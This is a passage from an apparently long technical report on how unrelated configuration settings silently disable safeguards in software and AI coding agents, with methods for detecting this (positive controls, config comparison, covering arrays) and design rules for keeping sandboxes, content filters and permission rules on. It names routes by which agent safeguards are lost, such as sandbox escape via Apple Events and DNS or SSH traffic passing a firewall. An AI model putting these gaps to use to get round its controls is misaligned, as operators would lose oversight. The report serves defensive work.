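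*Analyzing Configuration Dependencies of File Systems* (Mahmud, Gatla and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that settings that look unrelated can be linked. A file system organises the data on a disk, and an administrator configures it through several separate programs, such as one that creates it and another that resizes it. The researchers examined 78 configuration-related bugs in Ext4 and XFS, two Linux file systems. Of these, 75 (96%) appeared only with particular settings in at least two components.

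In two of the examples, DAX, a feature for direct access to storage, conflicted with options the researchers call "seemingly irrelevant". In one, data became corrupted when an administrator created the file system with the `inline_data` option and later mounted it with DAX on. In the other, DAX conflicted with the journal, a log that helps a file system recover after a crash, and changing the journalling mode during use could corrupt data.

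Mahmud and colleagues also wrote a program to extract dependencies from the code. It found 160 in the file systems Ext4, XFS and ZFS, of which 13 were false alarms. About 120 of the 160 involved more than one setting. When they compared the results with the Ext4 and XFS manuals, they found 17 dependencies that were missing from the manuals or documented incorrectly. For example, resizing an Ext4 file system that has the `bigalloc` option can corrupt it, but this was not in the manual.

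The 96% figure describes bugs that already involved settings, because the researchers found them partly by searching for words like "configuration" and "option". It therefore doesn't measure how often settings are linked. Most of the harm was damage to data, which somebody eventually notices, rather than a missing check. Still, the study shows that surprising links exist in mature, widely used and tested software. It also suggests that these links can cause trouble in normal use, since 72% of the bugs appeared during ordinary file operations once the settings were in place.

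### How many conditions a failure needs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has studied how many conditions have to coincide before software fails. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. No failure in any of these systems needed more than six conditions at once.

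NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the figures for the NASA system:

| Conditions needed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| One | 67% |
| One or two | 93% |
| One to three | 98% |

The medical devices showed a similar pattern. Of 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse, only three involved more than two conditions, and the most complex involved four. NIST also reviewed more than 3,000 reports of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Over 90% of the overflows seemed to need only one condition to occur.

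If safeguard flips follow this pattern, most need only one or two particular values, which would make them easier to find, and curl's certificate flaw belongs to a small minority that need more. But the data cover only failures that people found and reported, and a failure that needs five unusual settings is less likely to be among them. Many of the conditions were also inputs, such as a number a user typed, rather than settings. The medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the reports lacked enough information, and those could have been the complicated ones.

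The figures also don't measure how many failures there are. In a program with three faults and in one with three thousand, two-thirds of the faults could need only one condition. *GenTree* (2021) comes closer to a count. It describes a tool that works out which combinations of options determine whether each part of a program runs. For the Unix command `id`, which has ten on-off options and therefore 1,024 configurations, the tool found 32 such combinations. That is a small fraction of the possible combinations, but `id` is a tiny program that prints a user's identity, and it has no plugins, regions or providers.

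### How many deployments have a misconfiguration

The broadest data on deployments come from OWASP, a non-profit group that ranks the security risks of web applications. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) uses test results that security companies and other contributors supplied for over 2.8 million applications. It ranks misconfiguration second, up from fifth in 2021, and reports that 3.00% of the applications tested had at least one of the 16 types of weakness in that category.

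That percentage is hard to interpret. OWASP's longer entry on the category, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Security Misconfiguration*, states that 100% of the applications tested had some misconfiguration, with an "average incidence rate" of 3.00%. These statements can't all be literally true. The 3.00% may be an average over the 16 types of weakness. If so, anywhere from 3% to 48% of applications could have at least one. The 100% may be the share of applications that contributors tested for misconfiguration.

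Both figures include weak defaults and protections that nobody turned on, so neither is an exposure rate for safeguard flips. A scanner can detect that a page has no X-Frame-Options header, but not whether the administrator forgot it or a new caching line in nginx cancelled it. OWASP would also count some flips in a different category, because it places failing open under badly handled errors, a new category that ranks tenth.

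The 3.00% isn't an upper limit either. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what automated tests can find. An outside test can detect a missing header, but it usually can't show that a company expected its uploads to be scanned or its AI agent to have a list of denied commands.

### Support requests and outages

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, looked at the problems people ask for help with. They gathered 168,054 posts and bug reports about MySQL, PHP, Apache, nginx and other popular software, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,313. They kept the 772 in which the person who asked had accepted an answer and a change of settings fixed the problem. They sorted these cases by root cause:

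| Root cause | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A resource is unavailable | The configured port is already in use | 272 |
| The user misunderstood what a setting does | The user confused two similarly named timeouts | 259 |
| The settings break one of the software's rules | A buffer is larger than the permitted packet size | 171 |
| Components don't fit together | A plugin is too old for the server | 100 |

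The counts add up to 802 instead of 772, so the shares are only approximate.

A few of the cases involve a lost protection. One user misspelled a header name, which switched the build server Jenkins from encrypted to unencrypted connections. Another wanted to stop MySQL from accepting network connections and disabled the lines that set its port and address, but MySQL fell back to its default network settings and kept accepting connections. Neither is quite a case of an unrelated setting switching off a safeguard, since the first was a typing error and the second user never had the protection. Still, the MySQL user could have believed for a long time that the database was closed to the network.

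Of the 772 cases, 112 (14.5%) were silent, meaning that the software departed from what the user wanted without an error message or any hint of how to fix it. All 112 came from the group in which the user had misunderstood a setting. These users had still noticed that something was wrong and asked about it. Someone whose malware scanner has stopped without any warning has no reason to post a question, so 14.5% probably understates how common silent misconfigurations are. Liu and colleagues also excluded bugs in the software itself, such as the flaws in curl and Keras.

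Chen and colleagues cite a report that misconfigurations contributed to 16% of service-level incidents at Facebook. That figure is not an upper limit for safeguards switched off by unrelated settings, because service-level incidents are mostly outages and slowdowns, and a program that has lost a safeguard by failing open usually keeps working. Companies that investigate a break-in may also record how the attacker got in without asking why the check that should have stopped it was off.

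### Why OpenClaw's advisories don't give a rate

It is hard to calculate what percentage of the security flaws in OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose sign-in and origin checks failed behind proxies, depend on a proxy, plugin or mode, because the published lists don't agree on what to count. The security company AISLE put the number of disclosed flaws at 73 early in the project's history. Corgea lists 100 advisories and labels some of them as duplicates. flyingpenguin's later *OpenClaw is Cooked* refers to 433 numbered vulnerabilities in its title and 413 records in its text.

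The disagreement comes partly from timing and partly from how flaws are published. According to the software security company Socket, some flaws have only a GitHub advisory and no entry in the CVE system, which assigns the ID numbers most security tools rely on. A percentage based on either list would therefore leave out some flaws, and there is no complete, dated list to classify instead.

The totals also depend heavily on who looks for flaws. AISLE's own AI analyser found 15 of the first 73 flaws (21%). flyingpenguin found that two reporters, credited together, accounted for 11 of 24 numbered advisories published on one day in April. If a few people interested in proxies examine the program, the share of proxy flaws will rise without any change in the code. Even a complete list would give only the share of known flaws that need a certain setting, which is not one of the three rates.

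### Which cases become public

Most documented cases come from popular open-source software, because the code is public and many people read it. Cloud providers can fix a fault on their own servers without publishing an advisory, and outsiders may never review a company's internal tools. Behaviour the vendor intended, such as nginx's rule for inherited headers, usually gets no vulnerability number, however many sites it affects.

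Rare configurations attract less attention even within one program. *Do #ifdefs Influence the Occurrence of Vulnerabilities?* (2016) compared functions in the Linux kernel with and without known vulnerabilities. Whether a function was included in a build depended on an average of 2.3 configuration options for the vulnerable functions and 3.5 for the others. The researchers suggest that code that depends on fewer options ends up on more machines, so people find more of its flaws. If that is right, code behind many options isn't necessarily safer, because fewer people may have run it and found its flaws.

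The public record almost certainly also underrepresents settings that remove a protection without a visible error, because users are less likely to report them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 200 settings each remove a protection, 100 with a visible error and 100 without. If users report half of the visible faults and one in twenty of the silent ones, the record will contain 50 visible faults and 5 silent ones. Silent faults would then make up 9% of the record but 50% of the real total.

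Research has also tended to focus on visible failures. Liu and colleagues reviewed 60 papers on finding and fixing misconfigurations, and nearly all of those from before 2012 dealt with crashes and other obvious errors. Work on less obvious problems has grown since then, much of it on poor performance.

These effects all hide cases, but others make the problem look more common than it is. Security writers collect striking examples, and nobody publishes an advisory when a change to an unrelated setting, such as the storage region, leaves the malware scanner running.

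### What a random sample could show

A random sample would avoid most of these distortions. The file-sharing vendor has only 200 pairs and can examine them all, but a claim about software in general would require pairs drawn at random from many products. Let p be the true link rate and n the number of pairs in the sample. If the pairs are independent, the probability of finding no flips is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

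Suppose researchers test 300 pairs and find none. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

If researchers find no flips in a sample of 300, the link rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any sample of size n with no flips, this upper bound is roughly 3/n. Three flips in the same sample of 300 would give an estimate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

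A rate of 1% would not be very reassuring. With 200 pairs, the file-sharing software would have two links on average. If the links occurred independently, about 87% of products of that size would have at least one. For such products to average no more than one link for every ten products, p would have to be no higher than 0.05%. Researchers would need to test about 6,000 pairs without finding a flip to be confident that it was that low.

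The calculation also assumes that the test never misses a flip. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit after 300 clean pairs rises from 1% to about 1.25%. A test can miss a flip if the researchers tried only one of a setting's many possible values, or if the link appears only from a different starting configuration.

Pairs from the same product aren't independent either, since the same developers wrote them and probably made the same kinds of mistakes. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs from each product and ρ measures how alike those pairs are. With 30 pairs from each of ten products and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 pairs are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit is nearly 4%. Testing three pairs from each of 100 products would give a much tighter limit, though it would take longer to set up.

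Researchers can calculate the other two rates with the same arithmetic but different samples. For the exposure rate, they would test whether safeguards are on in a random sample of deployments, which requires the owners' permission. Owners who suspect a problem may be less willing to give it. For the incident share, they would draw incidents at random, but they could classify only those whose records show which safeguards were off and which setting had switched them off.

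## How to detect a safeguard that has been switched off

Researchers can't estimate how often safeguards are off without a reliable way to tell whether one is on. An operator with a single deployment has the same problem, and can use four methods:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and manuals | Source code or documentation | Possible links between settings and safeguards | Code on a provider's servers, and values chosen at run time |
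| Comparing effective configurations | A way to print the values in force | Safeguards whose values moved after a change | Safeguards that are listed as on but do nothing |
| Positive controls | A harmless input that the safeguard must catch | Evidence that the safeguard is on for one route | Other routes, and how well the safeguard works |
| Testing combinations | Repeatable deployments and positive controls | Settings that switch off a safeguard, alone or together | Flips that need more changes than the test covers |

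### Reading code and manuals

Tools that search code for links between settings often use *taint analysis*, which marks the variable holding a setting and follows every value the program computes from it. *Who is in Charge here?* (2025), a study of ten widely used programs, follows each setting until it reaches a conditional branch or a call to an outside function. The study uses the open-source tools ConfTainter for C and C++ and CFlow for Java.

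To look for safeguards that unrelated settings have switched off, an engineer would find the code branches that control whether each safeguard runs, then list every setting that affects them. On the file-sharing site, the list for the malware scanner would include the storage region. The engineer would still have to judge whether there was a good reason for the scanner to depend on the region.

*Precision* is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real dependencies that it finds. ConfD, a tool that Mahmud and colleagues wrote for file systems, had 92% precision, but they did not measure its recall. cDep, a tool for cloud systems, found 88% of the dependencies already known from the manuals.

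Tools that detect configuration dependencies are less precise when an engineer cares about only one kind of dependency. *The Same Only Different* (2025) tested several of these tools, including cDep, on dependencies that affect performance. The tools had good recall but poor precision, partly because they look for dependencies of every kind. An engineer looking only for dependencies that affect safeguards would probably also get many irrelevant results.

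Language models can help sort such a list. In *A Methodology for Evaluating RAG Systems*, Simon, Mailach and colleagues (2024) took 500 possible dependencies that an older tool had proposed in ten software projects. They labelled each one by hand as real or coincidental, then asked four models to do the same. GPT-4o did best, with a precision of 89% and a recall of 62%. Giving it manuals, forum posts and search results made it slightly worse. After the researchers added details of each project, worked examples and a clearer definition of a dependency, Llama 3 70B reached a precision of 85% and a recall of 93% on 50 new candidates.

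Both models are long out of date, and current ones would very likely score higher. GPT-4o's errors are still informative because 44 of the 91 involved inheritance and overrides, which is how nginx sites lose their security headers. The recall figures also exclude real dependencies that the older tool did not propose.

A checker that reads only configuration files can warn about faults that code elsewhere prevents. In *λA*, Qin Liu (2026) checked 835 AI agent configurations from GitHub for structural faults, such as an agent with no way to end its work. Liu estimated that only 54% of the warnings were correct when the checker read the configuration files alone. When it also read the accompanying Python code, between 96% and 100% were correct, though on smaller samples. In one example, the file gave an agent no tool for stopping, but the framework's own code handled stopping.

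Even a checker that reads code can miss where a value is set. The checker in *LLM Code Smells* (2026) examines one file at a time, and made 14 errors because the program set a value at run time or in another module. In one case, it reported that a model call had no limits, although another module had supplied them.

No tool can analyse code it doesn't have, such as the code on Anthropic's servers that sets Claude Code's feature flags. Usable tools are also scarce. Liu and colleagues reviewed research on misconfiguration and found only eleven publicly available tools for diagnosing it. Seven were not maintained, and nine worked only with particular software.

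### Comparing effective configurations

An operator who can't read the code can still compare its results:

1. List the safeguards and the value that each should have.
2. Print the effective configuration and save it.
3. Change one setting, and restart the program the way it normally runs.
4. Print the effective configuration again, and flag every safeguard whose value has moved.

Here are the results for two changes to the file-sharing site, each made from the same baseline:

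| Value in force | Baseline | Usage reporting turned off | Storage moved south |
|---|---|---|---|
| `usage_reporting` | on | off | on |
| `storage_region` | north | north | south |
| `attempt_limit` | 5 | **none** | 5 |
| `malware_scan` | on | on | on |

The comparison detects that the limit on password guessing is gone, though nobody asked to remove it, but it doesn't detect that the malware scan has stopped, because the program still lists the scan as on.

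The operator has to check the values in force, because they can differ from the values someone typed. Mahmud and colleagues give an example from mke2fs, the program that creates Ext4 file systems. If a user chooses a text encoding and disables the `casefold` feature in the same command, mke2fs enables `casefold` anyway, without a message, even though the command still shows it as disabled.

### Claude Code's diagnostic commands

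Several Claude Code commands print parts of the effective configuration. `/permissions` lists the permission rules in force. `/status` shows the source of the organisation's rules and, since version 2.1.242, any other source that Claude Code found but didn't select.

Another command, `claude doctor`, checks the installation without starting a session. Since version 2.1.248, it has included a line on whether the organisation's rules arrived from the web console. Anthropic lists four outcomes, each of which suggests something different for the administrator to check:

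| Outcome | What to check |
|---|---|
| The rules loaded | Whether they are the intended ones |
| The organisation has no rules configured | Whether the credential belongs to the right organisation |
| The download failed, with the cause and whether an earlier copy still applies | The connection to Anthropic |
| Claude Code skipped the download, with the reason | The provider, API address or type of credential |

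This is a good model for other software. The last three outcomes can all leave a session without the organisation's rules, so an administrator who saw only "no rules found" would have to work out why. An automated build that uses the company's Console key would presumably get the second outcome if the separate Console organisation has no rules.

The diagnostics can also reveal faults that don't appear in the settings file. An administrator might protect a managed settings file by making it readable only by root, the computer's administrator account. Claude Code normally runs under the developer's account, so it can't open the file. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, if no other administrator source supplies rules, every session then starts without any. `/status` and `claude doctor` both record the failure, and headless runs print an error.

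A typing mistake can have a similar effect. If Claude Code can't interpret the value of `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, it drops the value so that one mistake doesn't stop every session in the company. It then goes back to running commands without a sandbox when the sandbox can't start. `claude doctor` lists the dropped entry, but an administrator who only looks at the file could easily miss the mistake.

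All these reports depend on where the command runs. A build server may have a provider variable that the administrator's laptop lacks, so the command can show the rules as loaded on the laptop while every build skips them. The build job itself should run `claude doctor` before the agent starts and save the output.

Once a safeguard is known to be off, the comparison in Anthropic's *Debug your config* can help find the cause. The user starts a session with an empty configuration directory and checks whether the safeguard works again. If it does, the user copies the old files back one at a time until it stops working. Managed settings still apply in the clean session, so this finds faults only in the user's own configuration and the project's.

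### Positive controls

A *positive control* is a harmless input that a working safeguard must catch. The best-known example is the EICAR test file, which antivirus researchers created to let people check their software without handling real malware. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. The test file is 68 characters of ordinary text that also form a valid program for the old DOS operating system, which only prints a message. Most antivirus products recognise the text and react as if it were a virus.

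The file-sharing site's administrator could upload this file to each region. The northern region would reject it and the southern region would accept it, revealing the fault that comparing configurations missed. The administrator should also upload an ordinary document, since a site with broken uploads would reject the test file too.

EICAR also supplies its test file inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within an archive, to show how deeply a scanner looks. A program described by the SANS Internet Storm Center can also put the file in PDF and Excel files. Depending on its settings, a scanner might catch the plain file and miss the others.

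None of these versions measures how well a scanner detects real malware, because a scanner with years-old virus definitions should still recognise the test file. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) describes the test file's purpose as checking that security software "has been installed and is active", which is what needs checking when a safeguard may have been switched off.

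#### A content filter

A test of an AI content filter has to distinguish the filter's refusals from the model's, because the model may refuse a harmful request by itself. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a suitable signal. When a classifier stops one of Claude's answers, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal" and includes a category and an explanation. The test should look for that signal instead of searching the answer for an apology.

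In a 2025 edition of the same page, Anthropic also supplied a fixed test string that forces this kind of response. It was the closest equivalent to the EICAR file, but it was meant for testing how an application handles refusals, so a pass doesn't show that the classifier would catch harmful text. Frichette, who documented the string for security testers, now keeps that documentation online only for historical purposes, so developers should check that the string still works before relying on it.

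If a company's own guardrail has a list of blocked words, the company can test whether the guardrail runs on a particular route by adding a made-up word to the list and sending it in a request on that route. This test doesn't show whether the guardrail's violence filter is on.

#### A network block

Anthropic publishes a *development container*, a ready-made environment for running Claude Code, whose firewall allows connections only to approved destinations. The start-up script, shown in CodeFactor's *init firewall*, tests the firewall by trying to reach example.com, and stops with an error if the connection succeeds. It then tries to reach GitHub, which the firewall should allow, and treats failure as an error, because a machine with no network connection would pass the first test.

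The result applies only to web connections at start-up. According to Anthropic's *Development containers*, the firewall also permits outgoing connections for DNS, which looks up internet addresses, and SSH, which gives access to other computers. Data may therefore still be able to leave a container that passes.

#### A denied agent command

A test of a denied agent command needs more careful design. If the test asks Claude to run something dangerous, Claude may refuse, which leaves the deny rule untested. The administrator should instead create a harmless command that only prints a word, and deny it in the same central settings as the dangerous commands. If the settings don't arrive, the command runs and the word appears in the output.

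The project's settings should also contain an allow rule for the command, if the central settings permit such rules. Without that rule, a headless run in Manual mode would deny the command, and the test would pass, even if the central settings were not in force. A deny rule overrides an allow rule, so the command should still fail whenever the central settings are in force. The log should also show that Claude tried to run the command.

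### Sending the control by the real route

A control tests only the route the test file takes. If the administrator hands the EICAR file directly to the scanner, this shows that the scanner works, but not that the southern region uses it. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* is a web page that starts downloading the test file as soon as a browser opens the page, so the file arrives the way some real malware does. Trend Micro's *EICAR Test File* tells administrators to clear the browser's cache first, presumably because a browser that already holds a copy may not fetch the file through the scanner again.

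An AI application's route includes the account, provider, endpoint, region and client program, and whether a person is present. The Azure customer's filter worked on the portal's test page but not when an agent called the same deployment, so the customer had in effect run a control on the wrong route.

Regular controls also limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. In the earlier example of failing open, a daily control would have cut the expected harm from $21,600 to about $240, if someone had acted on the result immediately. Trained refusals, which are a matter of degree, have no such control.

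### Testing combinations of settings

A positive control shows whether a safeguard is on in one configuration. To find out which settings switch it off, an engineer has to repeat the control in other configurations.

The simplest plan is to start from a baseline and change one setting at a time. With n on/off settings, this takes n + 1 runs, including the baseline. It finds every case where a single change from that baseline switches a safeguard on or off, but misses cases that need two changes at once.

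Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical, since ten on/off settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A *covering array* is a much smaller set of test configurations in which every combination of values of any t settings appears at least once. For ten on/off settings, six configurations are enough to cover every combination of values for each pair of settings (t = 2).

In the following array for the file-sharing site's AI assistant, 0 means the setting has its baseline value and 1 means the engineer has changed it.

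| Setting | Baseline (0) | Changed (1) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | On | Off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider | Direct | Cloud | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign-in | Stored token | Helper script | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Region | North | South | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System image | Full | Slim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
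| Run mode | Interactive | Headless | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse proxy | None | Local | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Web search | Off | On | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Streaming | Off | On | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Language | English | Spanish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The array can be checked without going through every pair. In run 1, every setting has its baseline value. Each setting changes in three of the other five runs, and no two settings change in exactly the same three. Any two groups of three runs out of five overlap, so every pair of settings changes together at least once. Because the two groups differ, each setting in the pair also changes at least once while the other stays at its baseline.

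Ten settings with two possible values each form 45 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 180 combinations in total, and these six runs cover all of them. Changing one setting at a time takes eleven runs and covers only 135, because no run changes both settings in a pair.

Now suppose the assistant has two faults. The slim system image lacks a package that the sandbox needs, so the agent's commands can reach any network address. In the southern region, the content filter can check only complete answers, so it skips answers that the assistant streams to the user a few words at a time. If the engineer sends a positive control for each safeguard in every run, these are the results:

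| Safeguard | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | On | **Off** | On | **Off** | On | **Off** |
| Content filter | On | On | On | On | **Off** | On |

Changing one setting at a time would also have found the network fault, but not the filter fault, because the filter works in the south without streaming and in the north with it.

The engineer still has to find the causes. The system image is the only setting that changed in runs 2, 4 and 6 and in no others, so it is the likely cause of the network fault. Run 5 has six changed settings, which the engineer can restore one at a time in six more runs. The filter works again when the engineer restores only the region or turns off only streaming, and it stays off in the other four runs.

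The six-run array may miss a safeguard that switches off only when three settings change, because only 90 of the 120 possible groups of three settings change together in any run. Twelve runs can cover every combination of values for any three of the ten settings, which would be enough to catch a fault like curl's skipped certificate check. Pairs are still a sensible place to start, since 93% of failures in NIST's data from a NASA system needed no more than two conditions.

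Some combinations may also be impossible to run. If headless sessions couldn't connect through the local proxy, run 5 would fail before the engineer could send any controls. Since no other run combines streaming with the southern region, the engineer would miss the filter fault. The engineer would need to replace run 5 with runs that avoid the invalid combination but still cover the remaining pairs.

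Information about dependencies can help avoid such wasted runs. Mahmud and colleagues compared ConfD with Hydra, a configuration framework from Facebook that ignores dependencies. Hydra generated 56,592 configurations, of which about three-quarters were duplicates and 27% were invalid. ConfD generated 30, none of them duplicate or invalid.

Researchers ran an automatic bug finder on the Ext4 file system for two weeks. It found one fault with a single configuration and 17 when it switched to a new one every twelve hours. All of these faults made the system hang, so none was a silent loss of protection, but the result suggests that a team with limited time may learn more from varying the settings than from testing one configuration for longer.

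### Monitoring a running system

Tests before release can't detect a setting that someone changes afterwards or a change on a provider's servers. An operator can also monitor how many inputs each safeguard blocks and send an alert when the count falls to zero.

The difficulty is that a working filter sometimes has nothing to block. If it blocks an average of λ inputs a day, and these arrive independently, the chance of a day with none is e^(−λ):

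| Average blocks per day | Chance of a day with none | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 134 a year |
| 2 | 14% | 49 a year |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2 or 3 a year |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 60 years |

Real filters probably have more days without blocks than this, because one abusive user can account for most of a week's blocks and traffic often falls at weekends. The number of recorded blocks can also drop to zero when a system switches to a provider that marks refusals differently.

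Waiting longer before sending an alert reduces false alarms. For a filter that averages two blocks a day, five days in a row without a block are as unlikely as one such day for a filter that averages ten. But waiting five days means a missing filter can go unnoticed for that long.

The operator should also count blocks separately for each route. If the northern region averages nine blocks a day and the southern region averages one, losing the southern filter lowers the average total from ten to nine, which looks like ordinary variation. But an alert triggered by a day with no southern blocks would go off falsely on more than a third of days.

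Sending a daily positive control (a test input the filter should block) through each route largely solves this problem. A working filter then blocks at least one input a day, however little harmful traffic it gets. If the count of blocked inputs is zero, either the filter is off, the control didn't run or the counter is broken, and someone should investigate the same day.

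## How to design AI deployment configurations that keep safeguards on

A daily positive control can reveal a missing filter within a day, but a better design would keep the filter from disappearing at all. Let r_j be 1 if the operator requires safeguard j and 0 if not. In the notation of the formal definition, the program should run under configuration x only if

s_j(x) ≥ r_j for every safeguard j.

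An operator can still turn a safeguard off by setting r_j to 0, which is an informed opt-out. If any other change would turn it off, the program should stop or refuse the affected action. Each rule below prevents one way that programs break this condition, and each has a drawback.

| How the safeguard disappears | Design rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The software computes its default from another setting | Give it an explicit setting of its own | More settings to read and maintain |
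| A custom value replaces built-in protections | Add custom values to the protections | Teams find it harder to make exceptions |
| Some routes to the model lack it | Enforce it at a point that all routes pass | One mistake there affects everyone |
| The program can't perform the check and continues | Refuse to start, or refuse the action | Work stops |
| An option's name hides what it turns off | Name the option after the risk | Alarming names lose their effect if they are common |
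| Nobody notices | Report the effective safeguards at start-up | People skip long reports |

### Separate settings

A separate setting lets the operator specify what the program would otherwise have to infer, such as whether anyone is there to answer a prompt. Claude Code added one, `denyInsteadOfPrompting`, in version 2.1.319. According to Anthropic, turning it on makes Claude Code deny any action that would otherwise wait for a person's answer, in both interactive and headless sessions.

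The setting doesn't determine the permission mode, so in auto mode the classifier can still approve actions. An operator who wants the stricter behaviour has to set Manual mode as well. The setting also stops Claude Code from calling an approval callback, so a build that relies on one would start failing.

An operator who writes out every value no longer benefits when a vendor tightens a default. Before version 2.1.324, Claude Code ran sandboxed commands without a permission prompt by default. Anthropic then reversed the default, but anyone who had copied the old value into a settings file would have kept the looser behaviour. A program could reduce this problem by listing any configured values that are weaker than its current defaults.

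### Merging in the right direction

Merging is safer than replacing only if a custom value can't loosen the built-in rules. For lists of denied and allowed actions, that means combining them in opposite ways:

- Denied actions: D = D_built-in ∪ D_custom, so an action on either list is denied.
- Allowed actions: A = A_built-in ∩ A_custom, so an action has to be on both lists.

If the company allows an agent to run tests and push code, and a team allows it to run tests and deploy, the agent may only run tests. The drawback of this rule is that the team has to ask the company before the agent can deploy.

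In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an administrator's rule can require a prompt or forbid a command but can't allow one, and the most restrictive decision applies, according to a June 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Claude Code's option for merging administrators' policies is less strict because it also adds permissions from lower-ranked sources, so Anthropic advises using it only when administrators control all of those sources.

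An administrator can also add rules to auto mode's classifier, but each list must include the entry `"$defaults"`, or the new rules can replace the built-in ones. Someone who adds a rule against one risky command could therefore lose the rules against others. It would be safer to keep the built-in rules by default and require a special entry to remove them. Codex's automatic reviewer is closer to this, since an administrator's custom policy replaces only the section of the built-in instructions about the company.

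One policy can also replace another entirely. When a company uses Anthropic's desktop app with another provider, the app can give Claude Code a network allowlist and a file sandbox. By default, Claude Code ignores these once an administrator deploys any managed setting to the device. For example, if the administrator's first managed setting stopped scripts from running in web previews, deploying it would remove the network allowlist. Anthropic documents this effect and an option, `parentSettingsBehavior`, that keeps the app's restrictions.

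Similarly, if an organisation points Claude Code's sandbox at its own proxy, perhaps to log requests, Claude Code stops applying its lists of permitted and blocked domains to that traffic. If the proxy only keeps logs, the agent could reach any site. Claude Code could apply its lists before passing requests on, but it would need access to each request's destination.

### A point that all routes pass

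The right place for a safeguard depends on what the threat has to pass through. The operating system's sandbox is a better place to limit where data can go than a rule that denies specific commands. A rule that denies the download program curl matches the text of a command, so it can miss curl when it is started in another way. A network limit in the sandbox applies to every process that a sandboxed command starts, whatever its name.

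Harmful text has to pass between the application and the model, so a company can put its filter in a gateway there, send all of its applications' AI requests through it, and block other connections to AI providers. If the gateway called AWS's ApplyGuardrail operation, which also covers models that the customer hosts, the company could keep the same filter when it changed provider. But it would pay for an extra check on each request and depend on AWS even when it used someone else's model.

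Controlling safeguards centrally also spreads mistakes. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that a malformed guardrail identifier in an organisation's policy makes every Bedrock call across the target organisation fail. The system fails closed, and people will notice immediately, but a typing error can stop every application that uses Bedrock at once.

### Refusing without stopping everything

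A program should reject a setting that it can't apply, and tell the operator why. LiteLLM used to accept 43 routing settings in the wrong part of its configuration, where its router never read them. Since v1.100.0, it has rejected any of them that are misplaced, with an error that names the setting and where it belongs. These routing settings aren't safeguards, but the same treatment would suit the list of permitted models that LiteLLM accepts from a custom handler and then ignores.

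Claude Code applies this rule unevenly. It won't start if a managed settings file isn't valid JSON, even when another source supplies a valid policy. If it can't read a list of denied actions, it also withholds the permissions written beside that list. But if an organisation supplies its policy through a helper program that leaves out the outer `managedSettings` key, Claude Code applies none of the helper's rules and reports no error.

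Stopping the whole program is often unnecessary. When an administrator forbids Codex to read certain files, Codex limits the user to sandbox modes in which it can enforce the ban. This is the right approach because the safeguard determines the setting it needs. The protection is incomplete on Windows, where the ban covers Codex's own file tools but not the shell commands it runs.

If the sandbox passes the start-up check and then fails to initialise, Claude Code continues the session even with `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` on, but refuses each command that needs the sandbox. Claude can still read and edit files, so this disrupts work less than ending the session would.

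### Names and reports

Claude Code and Codex both have an option that lets sandboxed commands connect to every Unix socket, which can give a command broad control over other programs on the machine. The option is called `allowAllUnixSockets` in Claude Code and `dangerously_allow_all_unix_sockets` in Codex. The word "dangerously" gives a hurried reader a reason to check the manual.

Anthropic also names its settings inconsistently. `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` describes what the user gives up. `allowAppleEvents` sounds like a compatibility option, but according to Anthropic it removes code isolation on a Mac, because sandboxed commands can then launch other applications outside the sandbox. A name such as `allowEscapeThroughAppleEvents` would be uglier but more useful. Developers should save such names for real losses of protection, since people stop reading warnings that appear everywhere.

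At start-up, the program should test each safeguard and print whether it is on, where its rules came from and, if it is off, why. Repeating the configuration file isn't enough, because it would show `malware_scan: on` for the file-sharing site's southern region, where no scanner runs. For an unattended job, the program should also output the result in a form that another program can read, because a warning in a build log may go unread for months.

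### A coding agent that can switch providers

Suppose the file-sharing company's developers use a coding agent that can reach its model directly or through a cloud provider. Its configuration is short:

```
provider: direct
central_rules: on
sandbox: on
```

The agent's developers have written the following logic behind it:

```
if central_rules is on and provider is direct:
    download the company's list of denied commands
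if sandbox is on and the sandbox can start:
    run commands inside it
if a person is present:
    ask before risky actions
else:
    allow risky actions
```

The corrected configuration lists the safeguards the company requires:

```
provider: direct
allowed_providers: [direct, cloud]

required_safeguards:
    denied_commands: /etc/agent/denied.txt
    sandbox: [files, network]
    approval: ask, or deny if nobody can answer

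exceptions: none
```

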